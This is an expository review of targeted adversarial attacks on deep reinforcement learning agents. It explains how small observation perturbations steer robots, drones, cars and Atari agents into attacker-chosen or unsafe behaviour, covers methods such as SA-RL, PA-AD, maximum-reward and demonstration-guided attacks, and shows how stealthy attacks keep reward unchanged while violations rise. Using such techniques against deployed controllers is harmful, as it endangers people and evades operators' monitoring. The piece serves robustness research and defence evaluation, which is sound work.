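# Targeted behaviour attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents

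## Reinforcement learning agents and attacks on what they observe

A targeted behaviour attack makes a trained reinforcement learning agent do what an attacker has chosen. The attacker usually makes very small changes to the readings the agent receives from its cameras or sensors, without changing the agent or its surroundings. The agent then applies its trained rule to the altered readings. Research on such attacks grew out of work on image recognition, and most of it has aimed only to make the agent fail at its task. Making the agent carry out some other task is a different problem, though much of the mathematics is the same.

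### The agent and its task

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Everything the agent interacts with is called the environment. For example, the agent might control a simulated robot arm whose task is to open a sliding window. At each step the environment is in some state s, here a list of numbers such as the positions of the hand and the window's handle. The agent takes an action a, a small movement of the hand, and the environment moves to a new state s′. The transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible new state. The agent also receives a reward R(s, a, s′), a number that rises as the window opens. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes these parts in the standard way, as a Markov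 decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

The arm chooses its actions by a policy, π(a | s), which assigns a probability to each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network to raise the expected return, the sum of all rewards with later ones discounted:

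G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

Return is a single number and hides a good deal about how the arm behaves. A fuller description is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with the same discount on later steps:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

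Suppose the hand travels for three steps, reaches the handle and stays there. With γ = 0.9 and no end to the episode, the weights of all steps add up to 10. The three steps of travel account for 2.71 of this and the time at the handle for 7.29, so the arm spends about 73% of its discounted time at the handle. If the reward depends only on state and action, the expected return is the sum of each entry of ρ times the reward for that state and action. But two policies can earn the same return with quite different occupancy measures, which matters to an attacker who cares what the arm does as well as how well it scores.

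### Small changes to the input

Someone who knows a neural network that classifies images can change its answer by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, showed that trained policies have the same weakness. They attacked agents playing four Atari video games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders), using a technique from image recognition called the fast gradient sign method. For each pixel, the method computes whether brightening or darkening it would make the agent's preferred action less likely. It then changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that does so. Each change has almost no effect alone, but the effects add up across the 28,224 numbers in the agent's input, which consisted of four frames of 84 by 84 pixels.

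Huang and colleagues found that a change of ε = 0.001 in pixel brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the agent's score by half or more. This held for agents trained with three different algorithms, although those trained with the deep Q-network were more fragile. A change of 0.001 is smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the picture in that format erases it. An attacker working at this scale therefore has to alter the numbers between the camera and the network. Huang and colleagues also tried changing a few pixels by a lot. In Pong, this produced a fake ball below the real one, and the agent lost the point.

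These attacks treat each step on its own. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls them myopic, because an attack that only disrupts the current action may miss the sequence of harmless-looking actions that leads the agent into a trap. To plan over a whole episode, an attacker needs a model of how the altered observations and the environment interact.

### The state-adversarial decision process

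Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) model attacks on an agent's observations as a state-adversarial Markov decision process in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. This model adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a set B(s) of altered states that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is s. The agent under attack, called the victim, has a fixed policy. The attacker is a function ν that replaces s with an altered state ŝ from B(s), and the victim chooses its action based on ŝ. The environment still transitions from s, because the attack changes only what the victim observes.

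In most experiments, B(s) contains every state that differs from s by at most the attack budget ε in each component. For robots, researchers usually rescale the readings to a common scale before applying the budget. If the rescaled position of the handle is 0.40 and ε is 0.05, the adversary may report anything from 0.35 to 0.45, and may also shift every other reading by up to 0.05 at the same time. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a method that learns the target behaviour from preferences, computes the altered state as ŝ = s + εΔ, where Δ is a vector output by the adversary with every component between −1 and 1.

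Attacks on observations do not fit two older models that look similar. A partially observable Markov decision process also gives the agent imperfect readings, but the errors follow fixed probabilities, like sensor noise, whereas an attacker chooses them to do the most damage. In a two-player game, the opponent acts on the environment itself and can change its true state. This difference matters in practice because an attack on observations needs access only to a data channel.

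An adversary can also choose at random among several altered states. The victim's resulting behaviour is the perturbed policy, which Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2026), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, write as

(π∘ν)(a | s) = Σ_ŝ ν(ŝ | s) π(a | ŝ)

The probability that the victim takes action a is the sum, over all altered states, of the probability that the adversary shows that state times the probability that the victim then takes a. Suppose the arm has only two actions, opening the window and closing it, and two altered states lie within the budget. The numbers in this example are invented.

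| What the arm observes | Probability of being shown | Probability of "open" | Probability of "close" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state s | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Altered state ŝ₁ | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Altered state ŝ₂ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Result: perturbed policy | | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The probability of closing is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, compared with 0.1 without an attack. An adversary that always shows ŝ₁ raises it to 0.8, and no mixture can go higher because the formula is a weighted average. The attack can therefore only elicit actions that the victim's network already assigns to some observation within the budget. Sun and colleagues study the set of policies that an adversary can produce in this way. The set depends on the victim and the budget, and an attacker whose target policy lies outside it can only approximate that policy.

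How good an approximation is, one can measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same actions it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) log(P(a) / Q(a))

It is zero when P and Q are equal and grows as they move apart. If the attacker's target policy closes the window with probability 0.95, the unattacked arm has a divergence of about 2.38 from the target, using natural logarithms. The mixture in the table reduces this to 0.37, and showing ŝ₁ every time reduces it to 0.14. Swapping P and Q generally gives a different number. The divergence is infinite if the target policy gives zero probability to an action that the victim still takes, however rarely.

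Real robot arms have a continuous range of possible movements, and their policies typically output a bell curve centred on an average movement. When the victim's and target's curves have the same spread, the divergence between them is half the squared distance between their averages, measured in units of that spread. An attacker who lowers the divergence therefore moves the victim's average movement towards the target's.

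### Why finding the best adversary is a learning problem

With the victim fixed, the adversary faces a familiar kind of task. It receives the true state s and outputs an altered state ŝ. Everything after that, the victim's choice of action as much as the movement of the window, is a response from outside. The victim has become part of the environment. What is left is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the adversary is the agent and its "action" is the altered state. The new transition function is

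p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

The altered state affects only the victim's choice of action, and the result of that action still depends on the true state. Suppose the closing action moves the window one notch towards shut with probability 0.9, and the opening action never does. If the victim chooses the closing action with probability 0.8 when shown ŝ₁ and 0.4 when shown ŝ₂, the window moves a notch towards shut with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 respectively. The adversary doesn't need to know any of these probabilities, because it can learn by trial and error which altered state works, just as the arm learned which movements open windows.

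The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues contains the proof, for an attacker who wants to lower the victim's reward. Such an attacker gives the adversary the victim's reward with the sign reversed. Strictly, the same s, ŝ and s′ can come about through different actions with different rewards, so the formal version takes the average over the actions that could have led to s′:

R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = −[Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′)] / [Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)]

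Any altered state outside the budget earns a large penalty instead. The best adversary under this reward need not randomise: in each state it can always show the same altered state. (An attacker who wants to match a target policy that itself mixes actions may well do better with a mixture.)

Bai and colleagues restate the result as Lemma 3.1 of *RAT*, keeping the same transitions but replacing the reversed reward with one learned from human preferences. The left side of their printed formula has the victim's action where the altered state should be. Yamabe and colleagues object that the lemma has no proof or concrete reward, and they provide both for an attacker who wants to match a target policy. The objection about the reward is fair, but the transitions are the same as in the earlier proof and do not depend on the attacker's aim.

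A small experiment shows how much an adversary can gain from planning. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a grid with a goal and several traps, and computed the agent's best policy exactly, using a lookup table instead of a neural network. The adversary could only make the agent believe it was one cell away from its true position, but this repeatedly sent the agent into a trap. A policy that is optimal when observations are accurate can therefore perform poorly when they are not, even without the odd sensitivities of a neural network.

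Against a fixed adversary, the victim faces a partially observable process, in which good decisions may require a memory of past observations. If the adversary adapts to the victim, there may be no policy based on the current observation alone that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues proved this in a 2020 paper, using a toy environment with three states. In that environment, the normally optimal policy earns nothing once an adversary misreports the states, while choosing actions at random still earns something.

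### Two attacks that minimise reward

The direct way to use the result is to train a network as the adversary, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2021 with a method now known as SA-RL. At each step, the adversary's network reads the true state and outputs a change. The program adds this change to the state and clips the result to the budget. The victim acts on the clipped state, and the program stores the step with the victim's reward negated. After each batch of steps, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the adversary. The test victims were simulated walking and running robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Ant, a four-legged robot, earned 5,687 per episode undisturbed and −872 under attack. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, fell from 7,117 to −660. The strongest earlier attack only stopped the two robots from making progress, which left both with small positive scores, whereas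 SA-RL made them move backwards. These are the lowest results over many settings of the attack, which is reasonable for a worst-case test but overstates what a single run would typically achieve. The word "optimal" in the paper's title applies to the solution of the mathematical problem, which a trained network only approximates, as the paper acknowledges.

SA-RL has to learn an output as large as the observation, which is manageable for a robot with 17 readings but very hard for a video game. PA-AD, the method of Sun and colleagues, divides the work between a "director" and an "actor". The director uses reinforcement learning to learn in which direction to push the victim's action probabilities. The actor needs no training. It uses the victim's own network to search within the budget for the altered state that pushes the probabilities furthest in that direction. If the victim always takes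 its top-rated action, the director picks an action and the actor searches for an observation that triggers it. The director has few choices (an Atari game has at most 18 actions), and Sun and colleagues proved that the best director combined with an exact actor is an optimal adversary.

In Pong, with a budget of 0.0002, PA-AD lowered a deep Q-network agent's score from a perfect 21 to the worst possible, −21. SA-RL, with the same number of training steps, lowered it only to 20. On the simulated robots, the gap is smaller and PA-AD is not always the stronger attack. It lowered Ant's score to −2,580, well below SA-RL's result, but on HalfCheetah it reached −356 and SA-RL did more damage. The comparison is also uneven because PA-AD requires access to the victim's network and SA-RL does not.

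### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify attackers by their access to the victim's policy. A white-box attacker has the network with all its parameters and can calculate how each input affects each output. PA-AD needs white-box access. Yamabe and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who sees only the policy's inputs and the resulting actions. A no-box attacker sees only the inputs. The Behaviour Imitation Attack, Yamabe and colleagues' method, learns from recordings of the desired behaviour and can work with either black-box or no-box access.

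Older papers use "black-box" differently. Huang and colleagues used it for an attacker who cannot access the victim's network but can train a separate policy on the same task, compute altered images that fool that policy, and try them on the victim. The images often worked on the victim too, but less reliably when the attacker knew less about how the victim was trained.

An attack that needs little access to the victim's policy can still be hard to carry out, because it may have other requirements. SA-RL counts as black-box, but it needs the victim's reward at every step of training, which an outsider would rarely have. The experiments also let the attacker run the victim in a simulator for as long as the adversary takes to learn. Someone attacking a single robot arm on a factory floor would not have that opportunity.

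### What the attacker wants

Three kinds of attack on observations differ in the quantity that the adversary optimises. A reward-minimising attack minimises the perturbed policy's expected return. Against the window-opening arm, it succeeds if the window stays shut, whatever the arm does. A luring attack, often called "enchanting" in the literature, maximises the chance that the victim ends up in a chosen state, such as with its hand in a particular corner, without specifying how it gets there. A behaviour-targeted attack minimises the distance between the perturbed policy and a target policy, D(π∘ν, π_target). The attacker therefore prescribes how the arm should act throughout the episode, for example by going to the handle, gripping it and sliding the window shut. All three differ from poisoning attacks, which tamper with the victim's training.

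Reward-minimising and behaviour-targeted attacks overlap. Sun and colleagues point out that if an attacker knew the worst policy it could make the victim follow, it would then only have to steer the victim towards that policy. In that sense, a reward-minimising attack also has a target policy, which depends on the victim's own reward. A behaviour-targeted attacker chooses its target independently of that reward, and may choose a behaviour that lowers the victim's reward very little or not at all.

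Researchers use the word "targeted" in different ways. Yamabe and colleagues treat luring attacks as a separate class, while Bai and colleagues also call attacks "targeted" when the attacks direct an agent to one specific state. Sun and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for forcing a single action at a single step. Two attacks reported as successful targeted attacks may therefore give the attacker very different degrees of control over the victim.

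## Why a fall in reward is a poor measure of unsafe behaviour

Most papers on attacks against trained agents report how far the victim's return fell. This is the right measure if the attacker only wants the victim to fail at its task. But it can be a very misleading measure of danger, because designers write a reward to teach a task and may leave out much of what could go wrong.

Bai and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that collects coins in an area that also contains a bomb. They argue that earlier attacks keep the robot away from the coins, and that the researchers who designed them overlooked the possibility of driving it into the bomb. They give no numbers, so the numbers below are invented. The robot earns 1 point for each of 10 coins, with no discounting, and its reward has no term for the bomb.

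| | Coins | Hits the bomb | Return | Return with a penalty of 100 for the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | no | 10 | 10 |
| Attack A: robot trapped in a corner | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Attack B: robot steered into the bomb after 8 coins | 8 | yes | 8 | −92 |

Without the penalty, attack A reduces the robot's return by 10 points and attack B reduces it by 2. Ranking attacks by lost return would therefore make A the stronger, although it leaves the robot standing unharmed in a corner. A reward-minimising adversary would also learn A, because nothing in its training signal encourages it to steer the robot towards the bomb.

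In the last column, where the penalty is 100, attack B lowers the reward by 102 points, so an adversary that minimises reward will aim for the bomb, preferably before the robot has picked up any coins. The objection therefore holds only where the reward omits a harm or gives it too little weight.

A designer can easily give the penalty too little weight by accident. If the robot must pass 8 coins to reach the bomb, any penalty below 8 still leaves A ahead. Discounting can shrink even a large penalty to almost nothing. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 fifty steps ahead counts for about half a coin now.

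### Aims that cost the victim almost nothing

Some attacks would go unnoticed however carefully the designer set the penalties. Yamabe and colleagues describe a self-driving car that is rewarded for a quick, safe journey and heavily penalised for an accident. They accept that a reward-minimising attack would try to cause an accident, as the corrected coin example suggests. But an attacker might prefer to slow the car at a particular crossing to create congestion in a chosen district, or to steer it to a shop that profits from the visit. The car would still arrive, a little late, without incurring the accident penalty.

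Yamabe and colleagues also describe a recommendation system that reads a user's purchase history and earns reward for the user's satisfaction. An attacker who alters the history could make the system promote certain products or suppress others. If the promoted products are about as good as the ones they displace, satisfaction, and therefore reward, barely changes. Both scenarios are thought experiments that the researchers did not test. A designer could add a penalty for each such aim, but would first have to guess what the attacker wants.

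This limits the protection that certified defences can offer, since they guarantee only that the victim's return will not fall below a stated minimum under any attack within the budget. Suppose the recommender makes 10 recommendations, each for brand X or brand Y, and each earns 1 point because the user likes both brands equally. Suppose also that the system always recommends X without an attack, but that any purchase history can be altered, within the budget, to make it recommend Y.

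The return is 10 whatever the attacker does. A certificate could truthfully guarantee a return of 10 under every attack, and no guarantee could be stronger. Yet an attacker who receives 1 point for each recommendation of Y goes from 0 to 10, the most that anyone could gain. In symbols, the attacker's gain is

max_ν J_target(π∘ν) − J_target(π)

where J_target is the expected return under the attacker's own reward. The certificate limits the return under the victim's reward, and the two rewards need have nothing to do with each other.

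The guarantee does help when the attacker's gains lower the victim's reward. If the car normally earns 100 points, each detour to the shop loses it 2, and a certificate guarantees 90, then the attacker can cause at most five detours on average. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's, the attacker gains exactly what the victim loses, so the certificate limits the entire gain. Limiting the gain of every possible attacker requires a bound on how far the victim's behaviour can change, and Yamabe and colleagues derive such a bound.

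### Whether one number can express a goal

Bai and colleagues also claim, more generally, that rewards are not expressive enough to encode complex safety requirements. They support this by citing *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a response to *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). Silver and colleagues hypothesise that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", where reward is a scalar, a single number at each step. In a passage that Vamplew and colleagues quote, they maintain that such a number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk.

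One reply is that a weighted sum cannot select every sensible compromise. Suppose we score three policies for the coin robot out of 10 on coins and on safety. A greedy policy scores 10 and 0, a timid policy 0 and 10, and a balanced policy 4 and 4. Someone who judges a policy by its lower score will choose the balanced one. No weighted average ranks it first, because it always averages 4, while either the greedy or the timid policy averages at least 5.

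A robot that picks the greedy or the timid policy at random before each episode averages 5 on both scores, which beats the balanced policy. But half of its episodes have no safety at all, which matters only to someone who cares about each episode as well as the average.

Vamplew and colleagues also point to lexicographic orderings, in which one objective takes absolute priority over another. Suppose safety comes first and coins only break ties. One policy collects 10 coins but hits the bomb in 5% of episodes, and another collects 4 coins and never hits it. The second policy ranks higher under this ordering. If the reward instead subtracts 100 for hitting the bomb, the first policy averages 10 − 5 = 5 points and the second 4, so the risky policy ranks higher. Raising the penalty to 1,000 corrects this case, but the risky policy again averages 5 points if its risk is 0.5%. For any finite penalty,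 the same mistake occurs when the risk is small enough. It is less clear whether this matters in practice, since few designers would give up six coins to remove a one-in-a-billion risk.

Vamplew and colleagues concede that a scalar reward is enough for an agent to acquire knowledge or to imitate. But they worry about safety, partly because designers may not manage to write down a suitable scalar reward even if one exists. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a point for each round pebble and might learn to use tools, persuade people and build a corporation to get more pebbles. Vamplew and colleagues find this uncomfortably close to a well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips consumes every available resource. They recommend separate rewards for separate objectives, partly so that an operator can see which objective suffered when something goes wrong.

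The dispute over scalar rewards matters less for attacks than the citation suggests. One point for each visit to the shop is a valid scalar reward, but it is not the car's reward. The method of Bai and colleagues itself learns a scalar reward from preferences, and they report their tests of defences as average episode reward. Even if Silver and colleagues were right that some scalar could capture any goal, the victim's own reward would still be a poor measure of a harm that it leaves out.

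### Attacks that raise reward and harm together

Safe reinforcement learning counts harm separately from reward. Each step produces a reward and a cost, and the cost might be 1 whenever a robot leaves its permitted area. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays below a limit κ. Researchers call this problem a constrained Markov decision process. Because reward and cost are separate, an experimenter can measure how an attack affects each and test whether a fall in reward reflects unsafe behaviour.

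Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, call a policy tempting if it would earn more reward than the best policy that stays within the cost limit. Every tempting policy must therefore break the limit, so an attack that raises the return of an optimal victim must also make the victim unsafe. Liu and colleagues propose a maximum-reward attack, which increases the same reward the victim was trained to maximise. They call an attack effective if it raises cost and stealthy if it does not lower reward, because a sudden drop in reward might alert an operator.

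The argument holds only if the victim is exactly optimal and the attack's budget is large enough to raise the victim's return. A trained network is only roughly optimal, so an attack might improve its reward without causing any violation. The tasks must also contain a temptation, and Liu and colleagues considered only such tasks.

A maximum-reward attack uses the victim's network and a critic, a second network that estimates the future reward of each action in each state. At every step, the attacker searches within the budget for the altered observation that leads the victim to choose the action with the highest estimate. A maximum-cost attack works the same way, but its critic estimates future cost.

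The victims were simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots ("Ant"). In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for speed between two boundaries and incurs cost if it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted area. The budget was 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the other robots. Under the maximum-reward attack, victims without any special defence gave these averages per episode:

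| Task | Reward, no attack | Reward, attacked | Cost, no attack | Cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 359 | 0.0 | 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |

Reward and cost rose together in four of the six tasks, although the reward gains on Drone-Run and Ant-Run were smaller than the spread across episodes and training runs. Monitoring reward alone would have shown no problem in those four tasks, or even an improvement. Reward fell by a third on Car-Circle and by 83% on Drone-Circle, so Liu and colleagues' general claim that the attack maintains or increases reward is too strong.

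Those two falls are odd for an attack that maximises reward. With a perfect critic and a perfect search, the attack could not have lowered the victim's discounted return. The true observation is always among the options, and replacing an action with one of equal or higher value at every step never makes a policy worse. The likeliest causes are errors in the learned critic, which has to judge states that the victim seldom visits, and a search that misses the best observation. (The table also shows plain totals, whereas the critic estimates discounted ones.)

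Liu and colleagues also tested MAD, an older attack that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. It picks the altered observation that most changes the victim's action probabilities, as measured by KL divergence. In the simulator, MAD lowered reward well but barely raised cost, like attack A in the coin example. On Car-Circle it did less harm than random noise. Liu and colleagues suggest that a robot performing badly may stay away from the places where it could do damage. When they used MAD only in states that the cost critic rated as risky, it became more harmful, and on Drone-Circle it caused a cost of 29, more than either of their own attacks.

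These experiments show that an attack can lower reward a lot while causing little harm, or cause a lot of harm while lowering reward only a little, but they don't show that this usually happens. The designers of the Run tasks rewarded speed and also set a speed limit, so some conflict between reward and safety was built in. The comparison also lacks a trained reward-minimising adversary like SA-RL's, which might have found more harmful ways to lower reward than MAD did.

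### An attack learned from safe behaviour

The maximum-reward attack needs white-box access and the victim's critics. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts from 20 recorded episodes of a controller doing its job safely. The attacker also has a copy of the task environment, including the task reward, but never sees the safety rule or any record of a violation. The attacker sends no trial inputs to the victim during training and search, so the attack is closer to no-box than black-box, except that the recordings include the actions taken.

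The attacker builds three models from this material. The first, ĉ, is a network that scores states. It learns to output −1 for states in the recordings and +1 for states that the attacker's own agent visits in the copied environment. The attacker trains this agent to earn the task reward while avoiding high-scoring states, then updates ĉ on the agent's new episodes. After two rounds, the agent becomes the second model, the surrogate policy π_s, which stands in for the victim. The third model, f, learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the current observation and an action.

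At each step of the attack, the attacker reads the true observation o and looks for a change δ, within the budget, that maximises

ĉ( f( o, π_s(o + δ) ) )

The attacker estimates what the stand-in would do if it saw the altered observation, where that action would lead from the true state, and how much the result would differ from the safe recordings. It searches for the alteration in 25 small steps along the sign of the gradient, then gives the victim the altered observation. The attacker doesn't need the victim's gradients because it owns all three models.

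A high score only means that a state looks unlike the recordings, and such a state is not necessarily dangerous. Fan and colleagues checked this by training the score on shuffled labels and leaving the rest of the attack unchanged. At a budget of 0.10, the average cost on CarCircle was 52.8 with shuffled labels and 100.7 with real ones. On DroneRun, it was 83.9 with shuffled labels and 267.1 with real ones. This test used the victim's own gradients, so it isolates the value of the score but is weaker evidence about the full attack. The score evidently captures something about safety, although the attack still does considerable damage with a meaningless score.

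With the full attack, without access to the victim, the average number of violating steps in episodes of up to 300 steps was as follows:

| Task | No attack | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 1.1 | 80.6 (ε = 0.05) | 124.8 (ε = 0.20) |
| DroneCircle | 0.2 | 27.2 (ε = 0.01) | 54.8 (ε = 0.05) |
| DroneRun | 0.0 | 8.7 (ε = 0.05) | 256.1 (ε = 0.20) |

DroneRun gives the clearest case of a misleading reward. The drone earned 1,137 when undisturbed, 829 under the attack with the smallest budget and 964 under the attack with the largest. The smallest-budget attack reduced the reward by nearly twice as much as the largest-budget attack, even though it caused only about 9 violations compared with 256. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, the car's reward stayed within 4% of its normal value of 256.5 at every budget, while violations rose from almost none to about 12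 per episode.

Total cost can also be misleading. On DroneCircle, larger budgets made the drone break the rule more often per step, but total cost fell because more episodes ended early, leaving less time to accumulate it. The share of episodes cut short rose from 4% at a budget of 0.01 to 94% at 0.20. Fan and colleagues therefore report violations per step and early endings along with the total.

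The attack caused more harm than random noise in 12 of 15 cases, which covered five tasks with three budgets each. Two of the three exceptions were on DroneRun, where at a budget of 0.10 the attack caused 65.6 violations and uniform noise caused 128.8 in a smaller test. The attack beat both the maximum-reward and the maximum-cost attack in 7 cases, even though they had access to the victim's critics.

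The attacker does not need recordings of the victim itself. With recordings of another safe controller for the same task, the median cost was 1.03 times that obtained with the victim's own recordings. Fan and colleagues also tested the attack on a small wheeled robot driving round an indoor track. The attack drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs, while the robot stayed on the track in all 5 runs with random noise and all 20 without an attack. The attack altered the compressed camera image inside the robot's software, so an attacker would first have to break into that software.

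### Which victims resisted

Liu et al. and Fan et al. tested some of the same defences and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Liu et al. favour adversarial training, in which the victim learns while an attack alters its observations. They train with the maximum-reward or maximum-cost attack and increase its budget gradually, because a strong attack at the start can stop the victim from learning anything. The alternative is policy smoothing, which penalises the KL divergence between the victim's actions on true and altered observations.

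On Car-Circle, the maximum-reward attack caused a cost of 89 in undefended victims, 94 in smoothed ones and 1.7 in those trained against the same attack. However, adversarial training also lowered the normal reward from 447 to 275. Smoothing was more effective on Car-Run, where it reduced the cost from 184 to 12. In several other tasks, smoothing based on the two stronger attacks produced robots that earned almost no reward.

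The weak showing of smoothing is a little surprising, because Liu and colleagues also prove that insensitive policies are safer. Let L measure how fast the victim's action probabilities change with its observation, C be the largest cost in one step, and p the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. The expected total cost under attack is then at most

κ + 2LεC · (1/(1−γ) + 4γLε/(1−γ)²) · (p + γ/(1−γ))

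The bound shrinks to κ as L or ε goes to zero, but it is very loose at ordinary values. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.05 and L, C and p all equal to 1, it allows the discounted cost to exceed the limit by 20,800, although that cost can never be more than 100. With L = 0.01, the excess drops to about 12. The bound is useful only if the policy reacts very little to its observations, and moderate smoothing may fall well short of that.

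Fan and colleagues used a budget of 0.10 to attack versions of these victims that Liu and colleagues had released. Each entry is again the number of violating steps per episode.

| Victim's training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial, maximum-reward attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Adversarial, maximum-cost attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
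| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Smoothing, MAD | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothing, maximum-cost attack | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Smoothing, maximum-reward attack | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded: almost no normal reward |

Here smoothing reduced the harm in every relevant case, while adversarial training made the drone on DroneRun more vulnerable than it was without a defence. Against the victim smoothed with the maximum-cost attack, the new attack failed almost completely on CarCircle and DroneRun. On CarCircle, the cost reached only 7.5 even when the attack used the victim's own gradients, so a poor stand-in doesn't fully explain the failure. Smoothing again lowered normal reward, which on DroneRun was 553, compared with 1,137 without a defence.

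Several differences between the experiments could account for the conflict. Liu and colleagues trained and tested at budgets of 0.05 for cars and 0.025 for drones, so a budget of 0.10 is two to four times what the defended victims were trained on, if both papers scale the observations alike. They also tested adversarially trained victims against the kinds of attack used in training, whereas the later attack was new to all of them. Fan and colleagues tested one trained network for each combination of task and defence, while Liu and colleagues averaged over five. For smoothing with the maximum-cost attack, Liu and colleagues reported a cost of 91 on Car-Circle under that same attack, which suggests that the network scoring 0.8 may be unusually good.

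Owners of recordings might also try to weaken the attack by altering the recordings before release. Fan and colleagues added noise to the recorded observations or actions, or replaced some episodes with random behaviour. These changes usually weakened the attack on DroneCircle, but made it 2.4 to 25 times as harmful on DroneRun at budgets up to 0.10. On DroneCircle, they also made the recordings much less useful for training robots.

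On CarRun, some victims trained with FOCOPS, another safe-learning algorithm, drove more slowly, and this simpler protection worked better. They earned between 721 and 794 instead of 853, and the attack caused no violations at budgets up to 0.10. At 0.20 it caused between 29 and 68 per episode, compared with 257 for the faster car.

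## Attacks that aim at a fixed state, action or policy

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers built several attacks in which the attacker chooses the target before the attack begins. The target can be a single action, a state for the victim to reach, a reward for it to pursue or a whole policy for it to copy. Most of these attacks rely on finding a small change to the input that makes the victim take a particular action.

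### Forcing one action

Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to push agents away from their preferred action. With a small modification, the method pushes an agent towards any action a* that the attacker picks:

ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇ₛ log π(a* | s))

The gradient ∇ₛ log π(a* | s) shows how the log probability of a* changes as each pixel gets brighter, and the attack moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it. The attacker needs white-box access to compute the gradient. The method assumes that the log probability changes linearly with the pixel values, which becomes less accurate as ε grows. Iterative methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. They usually produce the chosen action more reliably, but they are slower.

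Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used an iterative method in two attacks on agents playing Atari games. The simpler attack minimises reward while altering as few frames as possible. At each step, the attacker computes the gap between the probabilities of the victim's most and least preferred actions:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

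If the gap exceeds a threshold, the attacker alters the frame so that the victim takes its least preferred action. In Pong, the gap is wide when the ball is about to pass the paddle and narrow when the ball is far away. One altered frame at a critical moment made the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball. Altering a frame when the ball was far away did the agent no harm. Across five games, attacking 25% of the steps did as much damage, on average, as attacking all of them.

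### Luring the victim to a chosen state

To bring a victim to a particular state, an attacker must first find a sequence of actions that leads there, then force the victim to take each one. In the luring attack of Lin and colleagues, the attacker specifies the target state as a game screen and chooses the number of steps, H, after which the victim should reach it.

Before the attack, the attacker trains a network to predict future screens from the current screen and a list of actions. This requires recordings of the game but no information about the victim. During the attack, the planning program draws 2,000 random action sequences of length H, predicts the last screen of each, and keeps the 400 sequences that end closest to the target. It then draws new sequences resembling those 400 and repeats the selection. After five rounds in total, it uses the best sequence as the plan.

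The attacker now searches for a change to the current frame that makes the victim take the first action of the plan. Each pixel changes by less than 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. This search needs white-box access. After the victim acts, the attacker discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one from the new frame.

Replanning matters because forced actions sometimes fail. If each one succeeds with probability 0.9, the chance of 40 successes in a row is about 1.5%. If the attacker replans at every step, a failed action delays the attack but does not make it fail.

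Lin and colleagues generated their targets automatically. They let the agent play for a while, saved the game, took H random actions and recorded the resulting screen as the target. Then they restored the saved game and attacked. A trial succeeded if the victim's final screen came within a fixed distance of the target. For H below 40, the attack succeeded in more than 70% of trials in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Q*bert. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the prediction network was less accurate.

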